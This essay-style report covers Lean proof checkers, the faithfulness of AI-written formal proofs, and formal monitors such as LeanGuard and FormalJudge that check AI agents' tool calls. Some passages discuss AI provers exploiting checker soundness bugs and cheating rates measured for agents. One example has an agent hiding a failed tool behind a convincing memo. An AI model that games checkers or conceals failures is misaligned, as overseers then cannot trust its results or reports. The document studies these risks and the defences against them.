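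If Lean's logic had a hidden contradiction, every correct checker would accept the same false proof, so adding another ordinary checker would not help. The verified checkers add a consistency theorem, which rules out such a contradiction if its assumption about set theory holds. A consistent system can still prove some false statements, but the Riemann hypothesis could not be one of them. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation could show it, and Lean could prove that the hypothesis is false. A Lean proof of the hypothesis would then make Lean inconsistent.

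Claude was involved at almost every stage. It helped find the proof, wrote con-leche and the proof that con-leche is consistent, and ran Sutherland's checks through Claude Code. Anyone uneasy about this can rely instead on nanoda and the official kernel, which people wrote, and can repeat the checks on their own computer if it has about 100 gigabytes of memory.

The certification covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also covered four other theorems, including the corresponding statement for a larger family called Dirichlet L-functions. None of this explains why the hypothesis is true, and the communities left that question to mathematicians. A version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November and passed the computer checks that Michael Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

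### Can an AI prover cheat the checker?

Buzzard has met two opposite reactions to AI-written Lean proofs, and he thinks the truth is more subtle than either. Some people say the proofs must be correct, because that's how Lean works. Others say a Lean proof doesn't tell us much, because Lean has had a soundness bug and may have others that AI systems will exploit for reward.

AI systems can find these bugs. AI helped Kumar, Selsam and Ilunga find theirs, and Kumar's exploit got past two checkers at once. There is much less evidence that AI systems do this unprompted. Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

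Models do cheat at other tasks, some far more often than others. The security start-up Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates can't be applied to proof checkers, which are much harder to fool than most tests. But because the rates differ nearly eightyfold between models, one expert's good experience with the agents he has watched is weak evidence about other agents.

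Agents may also leave the kernel alone because finding a soundness bug takes far more work than the tricks that Yao and colleagues saw, which were assuming the conclusion and weakening the theorem. Tools that compare the finished theorem with the original statement catch a weakened theorem, and a check for extra axioms helps catch unproved assumptions. As these checks block the easier tricks, exploiting a kernel bug becomes relatively more attractive.

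Training could make this worse even if the model isn't scheming. Suppose an AI prover makes 100 million attempts during training, and one in 10 million accidentally triggers a soundness bug. Training would then reward the model about ten times for whatever it did to trigger the bug.

Proof checkers still have advantages over other tests. Nobody can dispute that a checker is wrong to accept a proof of False, whereas people can disagree about whether an AI system cheated when it wrote an essay to please a grader. Once Gopinathan had a proof of False, the developers could fix the bug within an hour. Exported proofs can also be checked again months later, so when somebody discovers a bug, a company can run its model's earlier proofs through the repaired checker and see which ones fail. It would still have to retrain a model that had learned to rely on the bug.

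A verified checker makes cheating even harder, because a false proof would have to exploit the compiler, the hardware or a mistake in the consistency proof. Since con-leche is also faster than the official kernel, AI companies have little reason not to use it in training. It is one of the better examples of cooperation so far. Carneiro had been working on a verified checker for years, while Breitner and Claude had one within months, and it lowers the risk that people will rely on false proofs from an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted. By December there were rumors that AI had finished the missing theory for lean4lean too. The benefit is limited to Lean. Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal are in Lean, so a verified checker could in principle recheck them, but Claude's proofs about the 123 open-source libraries are in Rocq.

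The size of exported proofs may become the main difficulty in checking them independently. The exported Riemann proof takes up about 62 gigabytes, and at the same size per line, a library of a billion lines would take up about 3.6 terabytes. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external checkers won't scale that far. Lean's developers are working on a more compact format and on checkers that recheck only what has changed. Until those exist, the largest AI-written libraries will be the hardest to check independently.

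## Whether a checked statement says what was meant

Even a perfect checker only establishes that a proof proves the statement it comes with. Somebody still has to decide whether that is the statement they wanted. On Xena, Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Slightly rewritten, it is:

```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
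```

In words, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Fermat's claim was about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because this code only defines the statement and doesn't prove it.

Somebody would probably notice this mistake when trying to write the proof, since a sound checker never accepts a proof of something false. A wrong statement that happens to be true is more dangerous. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, imagine asking an AI to formalise 3/2 = 1.5. If the AI doesn't specify the type of number, Lean takes 3 and 2 to be natural numbers, for which division drops the remainder. The AI can then state that 3/2 = 1, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

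Software specifications can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a sorting function's specification requires only that its output be in order from smallest to largest. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input rules out this function, but still allows one that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The specification has to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with each value appearing the same number of times.

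### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard suggests asking four questions, in this order, before believing that Lean code shows a theorem to be correct:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The last three can be largely automated. For the third, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a "challenge" file containing the statement, a "solution" file containing the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. The tool checks that the solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge, using only those axioms. But if the challenge file contains Buzzard's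 false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, comparator cannot detect that this is the wrong statement.

A small audit shows that a project can do well on the fourth question and still fail the first. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes putting all four questions to the 26 Lean files behind a website that an AI model writes. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files had stopped compiling under the newest version of Lean, which was easy to fix. But 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. In most of the further discrepancies it lists, the file proved something about its own definition, while the page discussed the real thing that the definition was supposed to represent. AI agents did the reading, so they may have missed some cases.

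### What AI-written proofs actually state

Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code among the results in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. (That would be 40% of the manuscripts, slightly below the 45% he gives elsewhere in the same post.) For around 38 of the 290, or about 13%, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so the presence of Lean code doesn't guarantee that Lean has checked the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some of the formalisations were unfinished.

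Even when the code states the main theorem, it can be hard to tell whether it states it correctly. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The list includes 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Mathlib doesn't yet define most of these, so Axiom's statement relies on an AI-written library. The file imports over 250,000 lines of this library, and around 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

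He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the list of groups isn't too short, but much weaker evidence that it isn't too long. If the code defined the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a faulty definition let in too many groups, "every finite simple group is on this list" would still be true, and easier to prove.

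The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem has a far longer proof but is much easier to assess. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents worked on it, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. They generated around six billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces), and people gave them no mathematical guidance beyond an occasional instruction about what to do next. Buzzard had been leading a project, funded for five years, to formalise a more modern proof. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) notes that Fermat's was the last theorem left on a well-known list of 100 formalisation challenges.

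Nobody has to read all 13 million lines of code to know what they prove. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that was already in Mathlib, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It doesn't matter what the intermediate theorems state, as long as they lead to that statement. How much people have to read therefore depends on how many new definitions a theorem's statement needs, and hardly at all on the length of its proof.

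When the goal is to translate a whole book, every statement matters. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the translations. Meta's paper claimed that the AI had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a reader couldn't find one formalised without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly with other AI systems. This was one bad project, and the critics examined only parts of it. Chen and colleagues cite a broader audit, itself automated, that judged only about 43% of proved statements faithful. The AI-assisted audit of the CLEVER benchmark found arguably wrong specifications in half of its problems, which suggests that software has a similar problem.

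### A correct Lean proof of a wrong argument

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a false proof and asked for the argument in Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT worked out the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw it compile might conclude that the original argument was right.

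They found the same kind of mismatch in a proof that OpenAI announced in September and published both as a paper and in Lean. The proof is that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the speed of the fluid becomes infinite. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code uses a slightly different calculation.

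Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the final theorem to be correct, but they argue that Lean hasn't checked the paper's own argument. They don't claim that the paper contains an error. The missing check matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the argument or use one of its lemmas elsewhere, but much less to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

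ChatGPT also helped with the comparison. When they asked about this lemma, it identified the extra derivative and the lines responsible in under four minutes. They had told it where to look and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't test whether AI can find such problems by itself, but it suggests that AI can make the comparison much less work.

### The theorem about faithful translation

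Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into a formal language is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook that numbers all the polynomials with integer coefficients in a variable n and nine other variables. For polynomial number e, the book defines n_e as the smallest natural number n for which

*p_e(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0*

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x₉. It then defines r_e = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1.

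1. The remark holds for any number, so Lean can prove it in one line. But r_e is a number only if n_e exists, and a translator that preserves the book's meaning must refuse to translate the remark if it doesn't.
2. Polynomials can imitate computer programs. For any program, there is a polynomial of this kind for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. For that polynomial, n_e exists exactly when there is some input on which the program runs forever.
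3. No algorithm can decide this for every program, even with the help of an imaginary device that says whether any given program stops on any given input. With the device, a translator could try the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the program runs forever on one of them, the search will find it. If the program stops on every input, the search will never end. (Proving that no cleverer method works takes a further argument.)
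4. More complicated definitions of n_e, with longer chains of "for every" and "there exists", produce harder and harder versions of the problem.

They use "any computational problem" to mean any problem that an algorithm can solve with some finite number of limits. Deciding whether a program stops takes one limit. An algorithm can run the program for longer and longer, answering "no" until the program stops and "yes" from then on. The answer eventually settles on the right one, though nobody may be able to tell when it has. The question in step 3 takes two limits, one inside the other, and each harder version takes one more. A translator that could handle all the versions would need more than any finite number of limits.

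The theorem assumes a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none is possible. It doesn't apply to a translator that may say "I don't know" or ask the author whether n_e exists. The option to decline also weakens the undecidability objection to Guaranteed Safe AI, since a verifier can refuse a program it can't assess. Bastounis and colleagues don't rule out an AI that produces only faithful translations and sometimes gives up, but they call building one a major open problem.

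The theorem has almost no bearing on whether a particular statement is right. It concerns a single method that has to handle infinitely many cases, and an expert can see that Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is wrong without solving any of them. It also gives no reason to prefer human translators, because a person would find it just as hard to determine whether n_e exists.

They also describe a more worrying practical trap. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0), so n_e doesn't exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore set n_e to 0 and r_e to 1, and Lean would accept a proof of the remark about a number that the textbook never defined. A reader who knows the mathematics but not this convention probably won't spot the problem.

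### Specifying what people want

AI safety researchers have long worried that an AI system will follow its instructions exactly but miss what people meant. The Navier–Stokes result is a mild example. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official wording of the million-dollar problem, from 2000, includes an option in which an external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's model used a very contrived force to make the equations blow up. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that most experts had been thinking of the problem without a force, and that three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't work without one.

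Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already spent years developing ways to construct such forces, so the model didn't discover this loophole. But the case shows that a leading expert's wording can differ for 26 years from what most of the field wants, with little consequence until somebody can exploit the difference.

The incentives are similar too. Revising a proof until Lean accepts it doesn't reward an AI prover for preserving an argument that doesn't work, just as training on a test score doesn't reward a system for serving the test's purpose. In both cases, only the person who made the request can settle what they meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) makes this point about software, using the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The request could mean keeping one 2 or removing both, and a precise specification of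 either would be wrong for users who meant the other.

Checking that a formal statement says what was meant is easier in mathematics than in AI safety. Experts largely agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem means, and once they have checked a definition, everyone can reuse it. There is no agreed statement of what people want from an AI system. People disagree about what they want and change their minds, and a formal definition of physical harm would also need a model of the world. If a formal statement in mathematics is false, repeated failures to prove it give some warning, whereas an AI system can pursue a badly specified goal very successfully.

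Mistakes in a theorem are also easier to undo than mistakes in a safety specification. Lean's users could reject Meta's translations and leave Mathlib as it was. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes AI agents as interpreting ambiguous requests while taking actions that may have real-world side effects, and some of those effects can't be reversed. If AI systems still mistranslate textbooks whose meaning is settled, it would be unwise to let them write a safety specification that nobody reviews.

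### Reading fewer definitions

One remedy is to identify the definitions people need to read. Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Compass, starts from a theorem and collects everything its statement uses, then everything those definitions use, and so on. It leaves out anything that appears only in a proof, because Lean checks proofs. It also assumes Mathlib is correct.

| Theorem or project | Items before | Items left to read |
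|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| Existence of Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Five theorems about a digital signature scheme | 9 or more for each | 73% on average |

The signature scheme benefits least because most of its code consists of definitions. Software and AI systems may well have the same problem, since describing them usually takes many definitions that no standard library contains. Yanahama and Sannai measured only how many items remain, not whether reviewers with a shorter list find more mistakes.

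Prove2Me, the platform on which Claude's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, limits how much people have to read. They approve the main theorem, its definitions and a few milestones before a project starts, and AI agents can then add any number of intermediate results. To help people who don't read Lean, a separate AI agent translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original, and a person compares the translation with the original. For Buzzard's false theorem, a good translation would mention that a, b and c may be 0.

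This check can fail if the second agent misreads the Lean code, and Bastounis and colleagues object that translating back is as hard as the original translation. Their objection holds if the goal is a guarantee, but the check still seems useful for catching mistakes, because an agent that hasn't seen the original can't just repeat what the statement was supposed to say.

### Testing a specification

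People can also test a specification before anyone writes the program. Lahiri describes a method that checks the specification against examples of correct behavior. The specification should accept each correct output and reject altered versions of it. For a sorting function, one example might pair the input [3, 1, 2] with the output [1, 2, 3]. If the tester replaces that output with an empty list, the specification "the output is in order" still accepts it, which shows that the specification is incomplete.

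This method caught a very similar mistake in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two arrays. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both arrays, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The repaired version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both arrays. In the whole evaluation, the method found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent. Its success depends on which altered outputs are tried, and it would miss this gap if none of them were an empty list.

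Another approach is to ask the user only about cases that the request leaves unclear. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. By answering no, the user specifies that repeats don't count, without having to write any formal language. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

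Lahiri distinguishes this from autoformalisation, because a user's request is usually incomplete and a faithful translation could not supply what the user left out. The method needs only a person who can recognise the right answer in a particular case. That is easy for two short lists, but large programs have too many plausible versions to generate and compare. Lahiri also lists more basic open problems, such as what it would mean to specify the correct output of a machine-learning pipeline.

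## Checking AI agents' actions against formal rules

A company that uses an AI agent for customer service usually has a written refund policy. Nobody can state formally what people want from an AI system, but a refund policy is narrow enough to formalise. A program can then check each action the agent proposes against the policy, without a proof about the neural network itself. This is a much smaller version of ARIA's gatekeeper plan, with a list of rules in place of a world model.

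Agents act through tools, which are functions such as `issue_refund` that the company lets them call. The usual design has four steps:

1. A person or a language model translates the written policy into a formal one.
2. When the agent proposes a tool call, a monitor holds it back and describes it in the policy's terms, such as the tool, the customer, the amount and what has already happened.
3. A checker decides whether the call satisfies the policy. It may be an ordinary program, an automatic solver or a proof assistant.
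4. If the call passes, the tool runs. If not, the monitor blocks it and may tell the agent why.

Some systems instead check a whole plan before the agent starts, or a record of its actions afterwards.

In March 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced a commercial version in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. Customers can write rules in English, and software translates them into a policy language called Cedar. In an example from AWS, a sentence allowing refunds of less than $500 becomes the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, along with a check of which agent is making the request.

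### A £100 refund limit

Suppose a shop's policy is that its agent may refund at most £100 per customer per day, and only after an identity check. One formal version is:

*Allow a refund of £a to customer c only if a > 0, today's record contains a successful identity check of c, and a plus today's earlier refunds to c is at most 100.*

The checker accepts every call in sequence A but rejects the last one in sequence B:

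| Sequence | Proposed call | Identity check on record | Refunded earlier today | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Check identity | No | £0 | Allowed, and the check succeeds |
| A | Refund £60 | Yes | £0 | Allowed |
| A | Refund £40 | Yes | £60 | Allowed, because 60 + 40 = 100 |
| B | Check identity | No | £0 | Allowed, and the check succeeds |
| B | Refund £60 | Yes | £0 | Allowed |
| B | Refund £50 | Yes | £60 | Rejected, because 60 + 50 = 110 |

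Without the identity check, it would reject even a £1 refund.

Translating the policy required choices that the English sentence left open. Suppose the agent in sequence B now proposes £40. The call passes if only completed refunds count, because the total is £100, but fails if blocked attempts count too, because the total is then £150. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a rule about money "transferred" that software translated into Dogwood, a language for rules about sequences of actions, as a rule that counts attempts. "Per day" is ambiguous as well. Refunds of £80 at 11 p.m. and £80 at 1 a.m. are fine if the limit resets at midnight, but not if it covers any 24-hour period.

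AWS's software can check that a policy is well formed and uses the right names, but AWS warns that this "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". AWS also says its system can't enforce rules such as a daily limit across all of a customer's sessions, because the monitor has access only to the history of the current session. The shop's monitor would therefore have to get the day's total from the shop's refund records.

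Even if the rule is translated perfectly, an agent can follow it and still handle refunds wrongly. The record shows only that the identity check succeeded, so the caller may not be the customer. The agent could tell a customer who is owed £80 that the correct amount is £20, and then refund £20 without breaking the rule. The rule also never requires a refund, so an agent that refuses every refund satisfies it.

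### VeriGuard: a proof about the policy code

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes each policy as a Python function, along with formal conditions the function must meet. After a round of clarifying questions and tests, the verifier Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions for all inputs. This happens once, before the agent starts work. *interwhen* (2026) does something similar in Lean, because generated checkers are hard to inspect by hand.

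A language model writes both the function and the conditions that the proof checks it against. If the model misreads the shop's policy as £100 per refund, it may put the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues therefore want users to check the conditions themselves. While the agent is running, another language model reads its inputs and outputs and fills in the function's arguments, such as the customer and the amount. No proof covers whether this model reads them correctly.

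VeriGuard was tested on a benchmark in which attackers try to make agents misuse their tools. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defense. They never succeeded against VeriGuard or against a simpler guardrail that just asked a language model whether each action broke the policy. But agents completed more of their proper tasks with VeriGuard (63.3%) than with the simpler guardrail (40.2%).

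The proof probably contributed little to these results. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks had already fallen to 0% before the Nagini step. How the monitor responded to a violation mattered more for completing tasks. Agents completed 44.6% of their tasks when it only stopped the tool call, and 63.3% when it also named the broken rule and asked for a new plan. A proof could still catch a rare mistake that the benchmark doesn't trigger, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

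### FormalJudge: a verdict on what the agent did

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) checks the record of an agent's actions. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions. Software reads the answers directly from structured data where it can, and the model answers the rest. The system then writes the facts and rules in Dafny, and Z3, an automatic solver, determines the verdict.

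In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that "if flying, hotel must start on arrival day". The agent spends $750 on a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March. The booking passes the budget rule and correctly fails the date rule. But the formal date rule mistranslates the user's request. It only requires the hotel to start on or after the arrival day, so a hotel from 18 March would also satisfy it, and the solver can't detect this error.

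Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with other ways of using the same judge model, Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over agents built on seven different models, the share of correct verdicts was:

| Benchmark | Model judges directly | Model writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Users' constraints | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deception | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

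The FormalJudge paper reports an average gain of 16.6% over direct judgement, although its detailed results give an average of nearly 18 percentage points. It attributes the method's advantage over Python to formal proof, but the advantage more likely comes from how FormalJudge splits up the question. Once the facts are fixed, the solver only has to evaluate a formula such as "A and B and not C", and a line of Python would give the same answer.

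The deception results are the most relevant to AI safety. In one test, an agent had to summarise a PDF, but the tool for opening it failed. The agent wrote a convincing memo anyway, without mentioning the failure. FormalJudge labels this deceptive without needing a general definition of honesty, by checking that three things are true: a tool failed, the agent gave a substantial answer, and it didn't disclose the failure.

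The researchers had broken the tools on purpose, so they largely knew which answers were deceptive. For the other two benchmarks, the reference labels came from AI models, including the judge model itself, so the scores partly measure agreement between models. Zhou and colleagues trace most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to the language model's translation of the request or its reading of the record.

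### Lean4Agent: a proof about the plan

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies an agent's workflow, the written plan of steps it will follow. A language model labels each step with what it needs and what it should achieve. Lean then checks that earlier steps provide everything each later step needs. A refund workflow would fail this check if one branch reached the refund without an identity check.

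The proof assumes that every step works correctly. It could show that an identity check always comes before a refund, but not that the check works. Another part of the system checks whether the steps did what the proof assumed in actual runs. It uses Lean and ordinary programs for conditions that are precise enough, and a language model for the rest.

For each of two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues tested five models with three AI-written workflows that passed verification and three that failed. On 50 hard programming problems, agents with passing workflows solved 58.3% and those with failing workflows 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. With so few workflows, part of the difference may come from which ones the researchers picked. The experiment measured whether agents succeeded at their tasks, not whether they did harm.

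Wang and colleagues checked the language model's labels by hand and found that 36 of 1,460 (about 2.5%) were wrong. Correcting them didn't change whether any workflow passed. Translation can produce errors much more often. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns customer-service policies into rules for tool calls, had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. Its automatic checks find only structural faults, such as a rule that depends on information the tool doesn't receive.

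### From messy events to formal facts

The guarantees of all these systems depend on translating events correctly into formal facts. If "identity verified" enters the record by mistake, even a perfect checker will approve the refund.

Designers can reduce this problem by taking facts from databases instead of having a language model extract them from a conversation. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), an agent tries to refund an order to a credit card. The stored order shows that the customer paid with a gift card, so the monitor blocks the refund, and the agent resubmits it with the gift card.

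Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, combine this approach with a stronger proof. They wrote policies for retail, airline and telecom agents in Lean, 45 rules in all, and proved that the checker applies any such policy correctly to every possible history. It also records each approved call before the tool runs, so a refund whose outcome is still unknown would already count towards a limit. The guarantee has two conditions:

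*If the recorded facts match the real state of the system, and every call that matters goes through the monitor, then no call that the formal policy forbids will run.*

The proof doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent. In the experiments, a language model simulated the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations.

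Even narrow rules can prevent specific failures. In simulated customer service, agents without a monitor made at least 33 changes that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With LeanGuard monitoring them, they made none. This follows from LeanGuard's design, so its effect on task completion is more informative. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the monitor and 70.9% with it when they were told which rule they had broken, a difference that could be due to chance.

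The shop's £100 limit would work in the same way. If the shop serves 1,000 customers in a day, the agent can refund at most £100,000, whether it is confused, manipulated or pursuing a goal of its own. The limit still depends on accurate refund records, but a shop can audit those far more easily than a neural network.

Blocking individual tool calls can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write a plan, which Dafny checks before the agent uses any tool. For example, Dafny rejects a plan that cancels a flight booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown. A monitor then also checks each call. Across 207 tasks and four models, agents using it never broke a formal rule, while no other method avoided violations in more than 93% of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, agents using *SOTERIA* also completed 88%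 of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

The perfect score depended on the monitor. In a test with two of the models on 50 airline tasks, checking plans without the monitor left 12 violations for one model and 22 for the other, partly because agents don't always follow their plans. The score also measures compliance only with the formal rules, some of which He and colleagues corrected or added while auditing the results.

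So the reply succeeds for rules about things a company already records, such as amounts, owners and the order of events. It doesn't help with a requirement like acting in the customer's best financial interest. AWS says such a requirement belongs in an agent's instructions, training and evaluations because it sets no condition on any particular action. In security tests by Sankar and colleagues, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. In all of them, the harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement of company policy, and the monitor had approved no changes to the system.

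Formal rules are harder to apply to general-purpose agents than to refund agents. LeanGuard blocks any call whose effects it can't determine in advance, including general shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Coding agents use these commands for much of their work, while refund agents don't need them. Strict permissions also prevent some legitimate work. In the security tests, the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5% when they could read data but had no permission to change anything.

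## What keeps the communities apart and who connects them

Building a monitor like LeanGuard takes knowledge of both Lean proofs and language models, and few people have both. Skill was already a concern before AI provers were very useful. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) put 30 questions about research, industry and education to 130 leading experts in formal methods, the wider family of techniques that includes formal verification. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) surveyed professionals in Europe and North America. More of them intended to use formal methods, but they didn't find them easy to use. Nobody seems to have run a similar survey since AI began writing long proofs, so the newer evidence comes mostly from people trying to hire or train specialists.

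### Training and careers

Tan (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that the community able to verify software productively at scale remains small. Even stating a theorem can be slow for experts. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a well-known Lean project, a team of mathematicians needed a month to translate just the statement of the key intermediate theorem. Tan learned about formal verification from Tegmark, a physics professor, after a degree in physics and AI at MIT.

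*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* advises charities that want to fund verification quickly and considers who might lead the work. The most senior experts would be nearly impossible to recruit at short notice. Many are sceptical about AI, and some worry that low-quality AI-generated research would damage their reputations. Successful younger professors can't easily take leave, and new ones would have to leave the tenure track. PhD students could move more easily but lack experience and connections.

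The essay proposes an international fellowship, a summer school where verification researchers would learn about AI, and a two- to three-month online course for software engineers. Adam Chlipala, an MIT professor whom it names as a possible leader, replied in the comments that universities are already good at training people for this work. He would bet that individual American research groups produce more well-trained people for the task than all AI safety fellowships combined. He has an interest in the answer, since he invited funders to contact him. The essay's writer strongly agreed about the value of universities, although a PhD takes years.

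### Different papers, different words

Academic incentives also affect which problems people choose. According to the same essay, verification researchers fear any proof that might take a PhD student more than a year, because the student might never finish the paper, so they favor problems that automatic tools can reliably settle. Researchers in AI theorem proving can publish a better score on a benchmark. Safety researchers have many of their arguments in forum posts and comment threads, as the Guaranteed Safe AI dispute showed, and a professor gets little credit towards tenure for a good comment. Work that crosses the fields is also hard to review, as Open Philanthropy found with the HOL paper in 2016.

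Even the word "verification" causes confusion. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a workshop that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two safety nonprofits, held alongside a major computer security conference in May. More than 100 people discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without full access to its weights or the machines it runs on. The methods included formal verification, analog sensors and rerunning a computation to see if the result matches. In arms control, verification means checking that countries are keeping to a treaty. In the newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), Quinn Dougherty had to explain that a MIRI proposal for limiting AI development used the word in this sense.

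### Years of proof and short timelines

Many safety researchers expect dangerous AI within a few years, and verification has usually been slower than that. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that the effort grows with the square of a program's size. With seL4 as the reference point (about 10,000 lines and 20 person-years), a program of n lines would take

*20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years.*

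A program of 100,000 lines would need 2,000 person-years. If AI made the work ten times faster, 40 people working perfectly in parallel would still need five years. For Linux, with about 40 million lines, the formula gives 320 million person-years.

These figures are uncertain. The square law comes from a few measurements, some of them from seL4 itself. The essay also described a speed-up of three to ten times over the next few years as most plausible without a major effort, an estimate that already looks too low for some tasks. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries took weeks, though they mostly cover crashes rather than a full specification like seL4's.

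Adoption can be slow even after the proof is finished. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic, but few people use it. Its interface differs from that of OpenSSL, the popular unverified alternative, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch. Firefox had trouble adopting HACL*, a verified cryptography library, because the generated code didn't match the project's style. There is also a free-rider problem, because everyone who uses OpenSSL would benefit from a proof, but its maintainers would bear most of the burden.

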